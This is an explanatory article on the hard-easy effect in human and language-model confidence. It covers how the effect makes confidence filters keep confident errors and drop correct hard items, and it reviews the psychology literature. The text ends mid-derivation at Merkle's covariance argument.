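# The hard-easy effect in human and model confidence, and what it does to confidence filtering

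## What a confidence filter keeps and what it drops

The hard-easy effect is the tendency of people and language models to be overconfident in their answers to hard questions and underconfident in their answers to easy ones. Psychologists measured it with general-knowledge quizzes in the 1970s. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) found it in eleven language models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Llama.

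The hard-easy effect matters in practice because people often use confidence to decide which answers to keep. For example, a team that has a model label a hundred thousand documents may keep only the labels the model is nearly certain of. If the model's confidence doesn't fall enough on hard documents, the filter keeps wrong labels. But confidence usually does fall somewhat, so the filter also discards a large share of the hard documents, including many that the model labelled correctly. The size of each problem depends on the judge, and a few definitions let us measure both.

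### The terms

Confidence is the probability a judge assigns to its own answer being right. The judge may be a person or a model. The judge may state the probability, or a researcher may compute it from a model's output. A quiz-taker who names Lima as the capital of Peru and adds "90% sure" has a confidence of 0.9 in that answer.

The difficulty of an item is the chance that a judge gets it wrong. A question that 46 of 100 comparable judges miss is harder than one that 10 miss. Where possible, difficulty should be measured independently of the judge whose confidence is under study, partly because lucky guesses can make questions look easy and also make the judge look underconfident on them.

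Asking the judge to rate an item's difficulty is not much better. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a field experiment in which language models took a graduate economics exam, the models could identify the very hardest tasks, but their difficulty ratings for the rest barely tracked their success. Michael and colleagues are also wary of human ratings, because tasks that people find hard can be easy for a model, and models fail at some tasks that people find mundane.

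A judge is calibrated when confidence agrees with the share of right answers at every level. Of all the answers to which a calibrated judge gives 80%, 80% are right. With *s* for a confidence value:

P(the answer is right | confidence = *s*) = *s*, for every *s*

Merkle's *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence* describes a looser test that psychologists often use, which requires average confidence over a whole set of questions to equal the proportion correct. A judge can pass this test and still fail the strict one. For example, a judge might be right on 80% of the answers given with 0.9 confidence and 70% of those given with 0.6, with equally many of each. Average confidence and average accuracy are then both 0.75, although accuracy doesn't match confidence at either level.

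The overconfidence score is the difference between those two averages:

overconfidence score = mean confidence − share of right answers

A judge with a mean confidence of 0.75 who gets 60% right scores +0.15, which indicates overconfidence. If the same judge got 85% right, the score would be −0.10, which indicates underconfidence.

The hard-easy effect is a rise in the overconfidence score as items get harder. A judge who scores −0.10 on an easy set and +0.15 on a hard one shows the effect, as does a judge who scores +0.02 and +0.20. The score on the easy set is often negative, but the definition does not require it to be. Psychologists have long disputed how much of the effect comes from the judge and how much from the arithmetic of comparing averages, but a filter acts on the confidence values whatever produced them.

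A confidence filter keeps an answer or label only if its confidence exceeds a threshold, such as 0.8. Some filters instead keep a fixed share, such as the most confident half. In machine learning, filtering by a threshold is called selective classification, and the classifier abstains when its score is below the threshold.

### Why people filter

Labels from an unreliable judge are cheap. *Hide and Seek in Noise Labels* (2025) estimates that a label from ChatGPT costs under $0.003, about twenty times less than one from a crowd worker on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Experts cost more than crowd workers, and *FixMatch* (Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of medical applications where only a doctor can label the data. A buyer can afford to discard many of the cheap labels, provided there is some way to tell which ones to discard.

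Confidence partly separates right labels from wrong ones. *Can LLMs Reliably Annotate Bioassay Metadata to Improve Data Readiness?* (2026) compared labels from seven language models with reference labels on 1,097 entries from ChEMBL, a database of compounds and the laboratory tests run on them. High-confidence labels disagreed with the reference at most 5% of the time. Medium-confidence labels from two of the models, Claude and GPT-OSS 20B, disagreed 33% and 100% of the time, respectively. On a second task, detection, even high-confidence labels disagreed up to 10% of the time. The proposal based on these figures is for curators to accept confident labels that match the existing record and check the others themselves.

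*Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) describes this kind of triage as the dominant way of combining human and model labelling. It cites earlier work in which people relabelled only the least confident items and cut costs by 50 to 96%. A hard item that fails the filter goes to a person, who spends time labelling it. Confident errors pass the filter, so nobody reviews them.

Model training usually discards the items that a confidence filter rejects. A pseudo-label is a label that a model assigns to unlabelled data for use in training. The survey *Self-Training* (2022) gives the usual reason for setting a high confidence threshold, which is that labels with low confidence are more likely to be wrong. *SoftMatch* (2023) notes that a high threshold leaves fewer labels to train on, and *SeMi* (2025) adds that the discarded items include many hard examples of potential value. The same trade-off arises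 with weak labels, which come from a judge less capable than the model that will train on them.

Two rates describe what a filter does to a set of items. The retention rate, called coverage in work on selective classification, is the share of items that pass. If 30 of 100 items pass, retention is 30%. The retained error rate is the share of wrong answers among the items that pass. If 10 of those 30 have wrong answers, it is 33%. Each of those 10 is a confident error, a wrong answer with high enough confidence to pass the filter. Both rates need to be calculated separately for easy and hard items, because either rate can be acceptable for the whole set but poor for the hard items.

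### One thousand items

Suppose a judge answers 600 easy items and 400 hard ones, and gives each answer a confidence of either 0.9 or 0.6. The filter has a threshold of 0.8.

| | Easy | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Confidence 0.9 (of these, right) | 400 (388) | 120 (80) | 520 (468) |
| Confidence 0.6 (of these, right) | 200 (152) | 280 (136) | 480 (288) |
| Mean confidence | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.756 |
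| Share right | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.756 |
| Overconfidence score | −0.10 | +0.15 | 0 |
| Retention rate at threshold 0.8 | 67% | 30% | 52% |
| Retained error rate | 3% | 33% | 10% |

Overall, the judge is perfectly calibrated, so checking only the overall figures would reveal no error. Of the 520 answers with 0.9 confidence, 468 (90%) are right, and of the 480 with 0.6 confidence, 288 (60%) are right.

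On easy items, the judge's confidence averages 0.80 and it gets 90% right, so it is underconfident by 0.10. On hard items, its confidence averages 0.69 and it gets 54% right, so it is overconfident by 0.15. Accuracy drops by 36 points from easy to hard items, but confidence drops by only 11. The two errors cancel in the total because, at each confidence value, accuracy is higher than confidence on easy items and lower on hard ones.

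Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, give a medical example of this cancellation. A calibrated risk score assigns everyone in a group a 0.6 probability of cancer, and 60% of them have it, but the group could contain one subgroup in which everyone has cancer and another in which only 20% do. Grouping loss is the part of a forecaster's error that comes from giving such different cases the same score, and a check of overall calibration cannot detect it.

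This also happens in language models. Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024), in *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, asked Mistral-7B for the birth dates of about 5,000 people and computed its confidence from how well its repeated answers agreed. Overall, confidence was close to the share of correct answers. But calibration was worse for obscure people than for famous ones, as measured by how many Wikipedia pages link to them, and it was very poor for almost all the Indian and Chinese people in the set. Fame and nationality are only stand-ins for difficulty, but the mechanism is the same as in the table.

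The filter keeps 520 of the 1,000 items and reduces the number of wrong answers from 244 to 52. The error rate falls from 24% to 10% overall, from 10% to 3% on easy items, and from 46% to 33% on hard items. A user who sees a hard item that passed at "90% sure" therefore still has a one in three chance of getting a wrong answer.

The filter also changes the mix of items. Hard items make up 40% of the input but 23% of what the filter keeps (120 of 520), and they account for 40 of the 52 remaining errors. The filter drops 280 hard items, 136 of which the judge answered correctly. It therefore loses 63% of the judge's 216 right answers on hard items, compared with 28% of the right answers on easy items.

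### Why one recalibration does not help

The usual way to correct inaccurate confidence values is to rescale them using a sample of questions with known answers. If answers at 0.9 confidence are right only 80% of the time, a researcher maps 0.9 to 0.8 and corrects every other value in the same way. The result is a single function from old confidence to new. This function is normally increasing, so it keeps answers in the same order of confidence.

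This remedy changes nothing in the worked example, because the overall values are already correct. Any other increasing function would also fail to help, because it would still rank the 520 items at 0.9 above the 480 at 0.6. A threshold can then keep none of the items, the upper 520, or all of them. It can't replace a wrong hard item in the upper group with a right one from the lower group. Rescaling with the threshold fixed at 0.8 can change how many items pass, but moving the threshold would have the same effect.

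Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, prove in general that an increasing rescaling of confidence leaves the accepted set unchanged, and therefore also the selective-classification gap. This gap is the filter's shortfall in accuracy, at a given retention rate, compared with an ideal filter that ranks every right answer above every wrong one. In the example, the filter keeps 52% of the answers, and 90% of those are right. Since 75.6% of all answers are right, an ideal filter could keep 52% without including any wrong ones, so the gap is 0.10. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) has a similar lemma for a model that scores several candidate answers and picks the best. Apart from ties, no strictly increasing recalibration changes the pick.

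Temperature scaling, the most common method, is a small exception. It divides a model's raw scores for the possible answers by one constant before turning them into probabilities. With more than two possible answers, this can change which of two items has the higher top probability, so the ranking can shift a little. When Rabanser and Papernot tried it on CIFAR-100, a collection of images in 100 classes, it improved calibration for each of three networks but left the gap largely unchanged. Averaging the outputs of five separately trained networks reduced the gap most, because it reordered the items. These were image classifiers, but the argument about rankings applies to any kind of item.

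A correction that treats easy and hard items differently can reorder them. Chen and colleagues recalibrate each subgroup separately, which in the worked example would mean replacing every confidence value with the share of right answers in its cell of the table. Easy items would move from 0.9 to 0.97 and from 0.6 to 0.76, while hard items would move from 0.9 to 0.67 and from 0.6 to 0.49. This would remove the hard-easy effect and the 40 confident errors on hard items. But at a threshold of 0.8, only the 400 easy items at 0.97 would pass, so the filter would drop every hard item.

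### Two harms that pull against each other

This result comes from filtering itself, not from the particular numbers. On hard items, a filter drops right answers and keeps confident errors. Changing how strongly confidence responds to difficulty tends to reduce one of these problems and worsen the other, as a comparison of three judges shows. All three give the same 1,000 answers, with 540 right on easy items and 216 right on hard ones, and differ only in their confidence.

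One judge knows only how hard each item is, and gives every easy item a confidence of 0.90 and every hard item 0.54. Another is the judge from the worked example. The last ignores the item and picks 0.9 or 0.6 by coin toss. Its figures are averages over many tosses.

| Judge | Overconfidence score, easy / hard | Hard items kept (of 400) | Confident errors on hard items | Right answers on hard items lost (of 216) |
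|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty only | 0 / 0 | 0 | 0 | 216 |
| Worked example | −0.10 / +0.15 | 120 | 40 | 136 |
| Coin toss | −0.15 / +0.21 | 200 | 92 | 108 |

The judge whose confidence responds fully to difficulty shows no hard-easy effect, and the filter drops all of that judge's hard items. The coin-tosser shows the largest effect, and the filter keeps the most hard items, but it also lets through more than twice as many confident errors on them as it does for the judge in the worked example. Removing the hard-easy effect may therefore leave fewer hard items in the filtered set, even when the goal is to keep them.

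A theorem about fairness limits what any judge can do here. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, studied scores that estimate whether a person in one of two groups has some property, such as going on to reoffend. They showed that unless prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates, the scores cannot meet three conditions at once: calibration within each group, equal average scores across groups for people who have the property, and equal average scores across groups for people who do not.

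The theorem also applies here, with items in place of people, easy and hard items as the two groups, and a right answer as the property. Easy and hard items differ in base rate by definition. A fallible judge who is calibrated on both kinds therefore cannot match average confidence between easy and hard items for right answers and for wrong answers at the same time. The difficulty-only judge is calibrated on both kinds, and its average confidence in right answers is 0.90 on easy items and 0.54 on hard ones. The coin-tosser has the same average confidence, 0.75, in right and wrong answers on both kinds, and is calibrated on neither. *On Fairness and Calibration* (2017) adds that, if calibration is maintained, equalizing one type of error between groups increases the disparity in the other type.

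A judge that better tells its right answers from its wrong ones among the hard items can ease both harms at once. The overconfidence score does not measure this ability. In the worked example, the judge got 80 of the 120 hard items at 0.9 right, and 136 of the 280 at 0.6. If it had instead got 112 and 104 right, it would still have 216 hard items right and an average confidence of 0.69, so its overconfidence score on hard items would still be +0.15. The filter would keep the same number of hard items, but 8 of them would be confident errors instead of 40.

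## General-knowledge quizzes: the first measurements, and answers given with certainty

In 1960, Clarke found that errors cancelled in real listeners as they did in the worked example. Five listeners heard one of five words through headphones, mixed with noise, then picked the word and rated their confidence. All five looked well calibrated when he averaged over the words, but they tended to be overconfident about the words that were hard to make out and underconfident about the clearer ones.

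Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976), in *Calibration of Probabilities*, describe Clarke's experiment in a review of what psychologists then knew about confidence, which they brought up to date in a 1982 version. Much of the newer evidence came from experiments that Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff had just run themselves. The two published them in 1977 as *Do those who know more also know more about how much they know?*

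### How to read a calibration curve

Their questions had two possible answers, such as whether absinthe is a precious stone or a liqueur. Subjects picked the answer they thought more likely and then stated the probability that it was right. A blind guess is right half the time, so the scale runs from 0.5 for a guess to 1 for certainty. Psychologists call this the half-range method.

To draw a calibration curve, a researcher groups the answers by stated confidence and plots the share of right answers in each group against that confidence. A calibrated judge's curve follows the diagonal. A curve below the diagonal shows overconfidence, and a curve above it shows underconfidence.

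It is useful to compare the separate curves for easy and hard questions at a single confidence value. For the judge in the worked example, accuracy at 0.9 confidence would be 97% on the easy curve and 67% on the hard curve. But the curves don't show how many answers each point represents, and we need those counts to calculate a filter's retention rate.

### Two tasks that were nearly impossible

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff chose two of their tasks to be extremely difficult. In one, subjects looked at small sketches and said whether a European or an Asian child had drawn them. In the other, they studied stock market charts and predicted whether each stock would be higher or lower three weeks later. They got 53% of the sketches and 47% of the stocks right, about what they would get by guessing at random.

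Lichtenstein and colleagues report no sign of calibration on either task. High stated confidence did not usefully predict whether an answer was right, so a filter with a threshold of 0.9 would have reduced the number of answers without making them more reliable. About half of the answers it kept would have been wrong.

Mean confidence was never below 0.65 in the 16 experiments and parts of experiments that the two psychologists ran with the half-range method, so the subjects were not just answering 0.5 throughout. If those 16 include these two tasks, as they seem to, the overconfidence score was at least +0.12 for the sketches and +0.18 for the stocks.

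A little knowledge was enough to improve calibration. Two other groups judged whether a European or an American had written each of ten handwriting samples. The group that first studied ten similar samples marked with the writer's origin got 71% right and was much better calibrated than the group that studied unmarked samples, which got 51% right.

### Easy and hard questions in one quiz

For the general-knowledge quiz, 50 psychology graduate students answered a long list of two-alternative questions. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff split the questions into easy and hard by how many students got them right, and the students into best and worst by how many questions they got right.

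The two middle combinations were close to calibrated. The worst students got about 85% of the easy questions right with a mean confidence of 0.82, and the best students got about 69% of the hard ones right with a mean confidence of 0.71. The best students were substantially underconfident on easy questions, although their mean confidence was 0.86, and the worst students were substantially overconfident on hard questions, with a mean of 0.68.

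Lucky guesses can distort this way of sorting, because the same answers decide both which questions count as easy and how well the students did on them. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff also built separate hard and easy tests of 50 questions each from ones they had used before, because they worried that a mixed test might affect how people use the scale. A new group of 48 people took the hard test and another 45 took the easy one. Neither group's answers had been used to sort the questions, which also addressed the problem of lucky guesses. The curves were essentially the same as before.

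Across the 16 experiments and parts of experiments, the share of right answers ranged from 43% to 92%, a spread of 49 points, while mean confidence ranged from 65% to 86%, a spread of 21. People were less confident on harder sets, but they didn't lower their confidence enough to match the drop in accuracy. The correlation between accuracy and confidence was still 0.91, because correlation measures how closely the points follow a straight line and can be high even when that line is much too flat.

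Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000) report in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* that overconfidence changed to underconfidence where people got about 75% of the answers right. That is also the midpoint of the half-range scale, which runs from 50% to 100%. They point out that, on this scale, a group with half its answers right can't come out underconfident, and a group with every answer right can't come out overconfident. At least part of the pattern could therefore come from the scale.

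Knowing more about a subject seems to improve calibration mainly by making the questions easier. In 1977, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff reported giving psychology graduate students 50 questions about psychology and 50 about general knowledge. The students got 76% right on both sets, and their calibration was no better in their own field.

### What a threshold of 0.9 would have let through

The retained error rate can be estimated roughly for questions of all difficulties together. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) report that, typically, only about 75% of answers given with a confidence of 0.9 are right, and about 20% of the answers people call certain are wrong. A threshold just below 0.9 would therefore give a retained error rate between about 20% and 25%.

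For easy and hard questions taken separately, the graduate students' averages only set upper limits on retention. The worst students had a mean confidence of 0.68 on hard questions, so they can have given at most 45% of those answers a confidence of 0.9 or more. Even if every other answer was at 0.5, a larger share would have pulled the mean above 0.68. For the best students on easy questions, the same arithmetic gives a limit of 90%. Both true figures could be much lower. The hard curve lies below the easy one, so the retained error rate would have been higher on hard questions, but the averages don't show by how much.

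Two other experiments in the 1976 review do give both rates, for a filter that accepts only complete certainty. In 1974, Sieber had 20 students spread their probability over the four options of each question in a 20-question classroom exam. They put all of it on one option 77% of the time, and were right in 98.7% of those cases. In 1972, Staël von Holstein asked people to spread their probability over five ranges for the future movement of a stock. Only 40 of 7,896 forecasts put everything on one range, and only 12 of those 40 were right.

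A filter that kept only answers given with certainty would have kept 77% of the exam answers, about 1% of them wrong, and 0.5% of the stock forecasts, 70% of them wrong. The comparison is loose because the people and the number of options differed. But the forecasters' certain answers were unreliable even though they almost never claimed to be certain.

### Certain and wrong

General-knowledge questions fall between the exam and the stock market. In *Knowing with certainty*, also from 1977, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein looked only at answers to such questions that people had called absolutely certain. According to the textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, 70 to 85% of these answers were right.

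Perhaps people don't understand what a probability of 1 means, or use it as a rounded way of saying "very likely". To check, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein ran a second experiment in which the questions named two causes of death, such as leukaemia and drowning, and subjects stated odds instead of probabilities. Odds also make it easier to express differences between high levels of confidence. Subjects can state odds of 100 to 1, 1,000 to 1 or 10,000 to 1, which as probabilities all lie between 0.99 and 1.

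Koriat and colleagues summarise the work as showing that, across a variety of question and response formats, people were wrong about 20% of the time when they were certain. People were also willing to bet money on these answers, so they weren't using the top of the scale carelessly.

A user who finds too many errors with a confidence threshold of 0.8 can raise it to 0.9 or 0.95. On these questions, however, even the maximum threshold of 1.0 would leave about one in five of the accepted answers wrong.

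### Questions that mislead most people

The absinthe question shows how someone can be both sure and wrong. Absinthe is a liqueur, but many people confuse the word with amethyst, a precious stone. The answer seems to them like a memory rather than a guess.

Lichtenstein and colleagues call questions that most people get wrong "deceptive", such as whether potatoes are native to Ireland or Bolivia. A group can't be calibrated on such a question, because the lowest confidence anyone can state is 0.5. If only 30% choose Bolivia, the right answer, the group's overconfidence score is at least +0.20. Lichtenstein and colleagues therefore warn against experiments with only a few questions, which may happen to include many deceptive ones. Critics later objected more broadly to how researchers choose quiz questions.

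In later work on misleading questions, Koriat found that people are more confident in an answer the more other people choose it, whether or not it is right. He named this the consensuality principle. On most quiz questions the popular answer is right, so people are more confident in right answers than in wrong ones. When most people get a question wrong, those who give the wrong answer are on average more confident than those who give the right one.

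His explanation is that people who face the same question draw on much the same facts and associations. Each person recalls a few of these and feels confident if those few agree. With potatoes, most of what comes to mind (the famine, the national dishes) suggests Ireland. Someone who thinks mainly of Ireland picks it confidently, while someone who picks Bolivia has usually had to overrule some of those associations and feels less sure.

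Suppose 100 people answer the potato question, and 70 of them wrongly say Ireland. Half of those 70 are more than 80% sure, but only 6 of the 30 who say Bolivia are. A confidence threshold of 0.8 therefore keeps 35 wrong answers and 6 right ones, which raises the error rate from 70% to 85%. A higher threshold could raise it further.

Deceptive questions therefore differ from questions that are merely hard. On the sketches and the stock charts, people had no basis for choosing an answer, and their confidence was unrelated to whether they were right. On deceptive questions, people are more likely to be wrong when they are more confident. A low score alone doesn't always distinguish the two kinds, because a hard set of questions may contain both.

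### Does feedback remove the effect?

If people misjudge how hard a test is, telling them their results might correct them. Pulford and Colman (1997), in *Overconfidence*, tested this with 150 students. They used 60 questions from the board game Trivial Pursuit, such as what flavour Grand Marnier is (orange). They sorted these into 20 hard, 20 medium and 20 easy questions using the results of 57 other students, so that difficulty did not depend on the answers of the students under study. Each of the 150 students answered questions from only one level, and half the students heard the right answer after each question.

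There were no options to choose from. Students wrote down an answer and gave it a confidence anywhere between 0 and 100%.

| | Hard | Medium | Easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share right | 0.210 | 0.575 | 0.790 |
| Mean confidence | 0.285 | 0.480 | 0.676 |
| Overconfidence score | +0.075 | −0.095 | −0.114 |
| Score on first five questions | +0.133 | −0.093 | −0.088 |
| Score on last five questions | −0.011 | −0.038 | −0.130 |

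The hard-easy effect appeared here too, without the half-range scale. But these students were already underconfident on the medium questions, where they got 58% right, so they switched from overconfidence to underconfidence somewhere between 21% and 58% right. The 75% figure seems specific to two-option questions and shouldn't be applied to other formats.

Feedback had no significant effect, either overall or at any level of difficulty. The overall score was −0.056 for students who heard the answers and −0.033 for those who did not. On the hard questions, overconfidence disappeared after the first ten in both groups. Pulford and Colman suggest that students noticed for themselves how badly they were doing. That is plausible, but if every group heard the questions in the same order, the later ones may just have been less misleading. Students with easy questions stayed underconfident to the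 end.

Even the improvement on hard questions may not carry over to a filter. These students could learn from feedback that the whole test was hard, but a filter usually receives a mix of easy and hard items. Pulford and Colman expected feedback to be of little use with such a mix, because the judge can infer little from the last result about how hard the next question is.

Other methods have done somewhat better. Koriat and colleagues had people write down every reason they could think of for and against each possible answer. According to Pulford and Colman, this made them very well calibrated at every level of confidence except the highest, which is the level a strict filter relies on.

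In *Categorical Confidence*, Fischhoff, MacGregor and Lichtenstein (1983) judged that few methods had worked, and suspected that even those had not given people a better sense of what they knew, but had perhaps only hinted at how their answers should change. If people lowered every confidence by the same amount, the ranking of their answers by confidence would stay the same, and filtering by confidence would work no better.

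## A review of 130 quiz samples: is the effect in the judge or in the arithmetic?

After most attempts to correct people's confidence had failed, several researchers in the early 1990s asked whether people's judgment was at fault at all. The dispute that followed produced three main explanations of the hard-easy effect: people weigh evidence badly, researchers pick misleading questions, or people make random errors when they report their confidence.

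### Strong evidence that carries little weight

Griffin and Tversky (1992), in *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence*, argued that people base their confidence on the strength of evidence and neglect its weight. Strength is how clearly the evidence points one way. Weight is how reliable the evidence is, which often depends on how much of it there is.

Suppose a coin lands on one of its sides 60% of the time, and someone has to work out which side. Three heads in three tosses and ten heads in 17 tosses are equally good evidence that the coin favours heads. Each head multiplies the odds that it does by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5, so only the difference between the two counts matters. That difference is three in both cases, which makes the chance that the coin favours heads 77%. Someone who goes by strength will be much surer after the three straight heads,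 because all of those tosses were heads, compared with only slightly more than half of the 17.

This habit could produce the hard-easy effect. On a hard question, a person may have a few vivid impressions that point clearly to one answer but have little to do with the truth, and would then be too confident. On an easy question, the person may have plenty of good evidence that is a little mixed, and would then not be confident enough.

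Griffin and Tversky asked people to compare American states. Participants got 68% right on population, 51% on voting rates and 49% on education levels, and they were overconfident. People have impressions of most states, but judging by these scores, those impressions didn't help with voting or education.

### Questions chosen to mislead

Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, attribute the miscalibration to how quiz questions are chosen. They compare a quiz-taker to a wine expert whose friend brings bottles from his cellar and asks where the grapes grew. The expert's confidence suits ordinary bottles, but the friend sometimes picks an atypical one to test him. Quiz writers similarly tend to ask whether New York or Rome is farther north, which almost everyone gets wrong, rather than whether Berlin or Rome is.

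On their theory, people who can't recall an answer look for a cue. Asked which of two West German cities is larger, they might consider whether either has a team in the top football league. In the 1988/89 season, if only one of two large cities had such a team, that city was larger 91% of the time. Someone who has learned this pattern from experience will choose the city with the team and be about 91% confident. That confidence is right for city pairs in general, but too high for a quiz made up of the exceptions.

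To test this, Gigerenzer and colleagues drew 25 cities at random from the 65 in West Germany with more than 100,000 inhabitants and asked 80 students about all 300 possible pairs. The students also answered 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study.

| | General-knowledge questions | Random city pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Share right | 0.529 | 0.717 |
| Mean confidence | 0.667 | 0.708 |
| Overconfidence score | +0.138 | −0.009 |
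| Share right among answers given with certainty | 0.724 | 0.908 |

A second experiment with 97 new students gave scores of +0.154 and +0.028.

Griffin and Tversky replied that the city questions were also easier, so the hard-easy effect could account for the whole difference. Gigerenzer and colleagues had already picked out 50 city questions that were as hard as the general-knowledge ones, and found the same overconfidence on them. That rules out the subject matter as the cause. But picking hard questions out of a random set is also a form of selection, so the comparison can't separate the effect of selection from the effect of difficulty.

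Cases where the harder set produces less overconfidence would better distinguish the two explanations. In a 1987 experiment by Ronis and Yates, people predicted basketball games less accurately than they answered general-knowledge questions, but were more overconfident about the general-knowledge questions. Gigerenzer and colleagues point out that nobody can select games for their surprising results before the teams have played. Merkle counts four such reversals across two studies, and answers that a pair of tests is too few to establish a trend, since two tests can easily go against a pattern that holds over many.

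### Random errors in reporting

Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Over- and Underconfidence*, started from two bodies of research that seemed to contradict each other. Studies that sorted judgments by an event's objective probability found people too cautious, while studies that sorted them by stated confidence found people too sure. Random error in people's stated confidence can produce both results from the same data.

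Suppose a judge answers 200 easy items, on which it has a 90% chance of being right, and 200 hard ones, on which it has a 60% chance. It estimates these chances correctly, but a quarter of the time it reports the wrong one, giving 0.6 for an easy item or 0.9 for a hard one.

| | Reported 0.9 (of these, right) | Reported 0.6 (of these, right) | Mean confidence | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
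| 200 easy items | 150 (135) | 50 (45) | 0.825 | 0.90 |
| 200 hard items | 50 (30) | 150 (90) | 0.675 | 0.60 |
| All 400 | 200 (165) | 200 (135) | 0.75 | 0.75 |

When its answers are sorted by stated confidence, the judge looks overconfident at the top of the scale, because only 82.5% of its answers at 0.9 are right. When they are sorted by difficulty, it shows the hard-easy effect, with underconfidence on easy items (a score of −0.075) and overconfidence on hard ones (+0.075). Both patterns appear even though the judge only makes occasional errors and has no tendency to overrate or underrate itself.

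Harvey (1997) objected that supporters of this account seem to use "overconfidence" to mean something quite different from what cognitive psychologists had set out to explain. Those psychologists were looking for a fault in how people reason, and that fault may exist even if noise can produce the same effect. To find out how much of the effect comes from noise, someone had to estimate the size of the noise.

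### Selected and random questions compared

Juslin and colleagues gathered every suitable study they could find by June 1998. The studies all used general-knowledge questions and the half-range method, and together they provided 130 samples with different participants. Juslin and colleagues classed 35 samples as representative because the study drew its questions at random from a defined population, such as all the countries of the world. They classed the other 95 as selected. Few studies explained where their questions came from, so some of the selected samples may also have been close to random, which would make the difference between the groups look smaller than it is.

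| | 95 selected samples | 35 representative samples |
|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Share right | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Overconfidence score | +0.09 | +0.01 |
| Average size of the score, ignoring its sign | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Score in samples matched at 0.65 right | +0.10 | +0.05 |

People were equally confident on both kinds of question and did worse on the selected ones, as Gigerenzer and colleagues had predicted.

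The last row addresses Griffin and Tversky's objection. Juslin and colleagues compared the 12 representative samples in which people got less than 70% right with 29 selected samples that had the same shares of right answers. The selected samples showed twice as much overconfidence, so something about selection matters beyond difficulty. But the representative samples, whose questions nobody had picked for being misleading, still scored +0.05 (±0.02), so selection can't be the whole explanation either. The studies also differed in many other ways, and about half of the representative samples came from the reviewers' own laboratory.

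Both groups showed the hard-easy effect. For each 10-point increase in accuracy, the overconfidence score was 7.2 points lower in the selected samples and 5.3 points lower in the representative ones. When Juslin and colleagues plotted the scores against mean confidence instead of accuracy, neither slope differed reliably from zero, so samples with higher confidence were not reliably more overconfident. As with the judge who slips, the pattern depends on which variable the researcher sorts by.

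### Correcting for the scale and for luck

Juslin and colleagues then tried to work out how much of the slope came from the method. They used 17 representative samples from their own laboratory, for which they had the raw answers, and corrected for two problems.

One cause is that the confidence scale has limits, at 0.5 and 1. Suppose people's reports vary randomly around what they really think. A person who is certain can then err only downwards, and a person who is guessing can err only upwards. Easy sets contain many answers near the top of the scale and hard sets many near the bottom, so the random variation lowers average confidence on easy sets and raises it on hard ones. Juslin and colleagues fitted a model to almost 40,000 answers and estimated that this variation had a variance of 0.02, or a standard deviation of 0.14. In the model, this alone gives a slope of −0.22. A sample with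 half its answers right would score +0.06, and one with every answer right would score −0.06.

The other problem is linear dependency. The share of right answers appears twice in the analysis, once as the measure of difficulty and again in the overconfidence score, where it is subtracted. Any luck in that share therefore pushes the two measures in opposite directions. Juslin and colleagues illustrate this with four imaginary samples.

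| Sample | Mean confidence | True ability | Luck | Observed share right | Overconfidence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | +0.05 | 0.80 | −0.05 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.75 | −0.05 | 0.70 | +0.05 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 | +0.05 | 0.80 | −0.05 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.75 | −0.05 | 0.70 | +0.05 |

All four samples are equally hard, and confidence matches ability in each. But two samples have low accuracy by chance, so they look hard and overconfident, while the two with high accuracy by chance look easy and underconfident. The correlation between accuracy and the overconfidence score is −1.

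Klayman and others had recently published a remedy, which is to split each sample's questions in two. One part measures how hard the sample is, and the other measures overconfidence. Luck in one part doesn't affect the other, so it can't create a slope. The parts can also swap roles, so each sample gives two data points. Klayman's group had applied this method to eight topics and no longer found a significant hard-easy effect.

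| Juslin and colleagues' own samples | Slope, with 95% margin | Share of variation in the score that accuracy accounts for |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | −0.63 ± 0.31 | 51% |
| Corrected for scale ends | −0.41 ± 0.31 | 31% |
| Corrected for linear dependency | −0.42 ± 0.27 | 23% |
| Corrected for both | −0.20 ± 0.27 | 6% |

After both corrections, the predicted score is +0.03 for a sample that got half its answers right and −0.06 for one that got them all right. Juslin and colleagues conclude that the remaining effect is modest, and that general-knowledge quizzes offer little or no evidence of biased reasoning.

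The corrected slope is less certain than that conclusion suggests. Its margin runs from −0.47 to +0.07, so the data are consistent with no effect, but also with an effect that has three-quarters of the original slope. The correction for scale ends assumes that the wobble is pure noise. Merkle reports later work indicating that such estimates probably include some systematic bias. If so, the correction removes part of the effect it should leave in place. Juslin and colleagues themselves warn that errors may build up when one correction is applied on top of another.

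They also describe a third problem, regression, which they did not correct for separately. Accuracy and confidence are imperfectly correlated across sets of questions, so the sets with the most extreme accuracy tend to have less extreme confidence. Some of this comes from measurement error. The rest would recur in every repetition, because people really are too confident about some topics they do badly on. Juslin and colleagues accept that this part is more genuine, but doubt that a bias in reasoning explains it. If people are overconfident because they search their memories for reasons that support their answer, then to become underconfident on easy quizzes they would have to start searching for reasons against it.

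### Why almost every judge shows the effect

Merkle set aside the causes and asked what has to be true of the numbers for a hard-easy effect to appear. Suppose a judge takes many tests. For each test, let *d* be the share of right answers and *f* the mean confidence, so that the overconfidence score is *f* − *d*. The judge shows the hard-easy effect if *d* and *f* − *d* have a negative covariance, which means that the score tends to fall as accuracy rises. The covariance splits into two parts:

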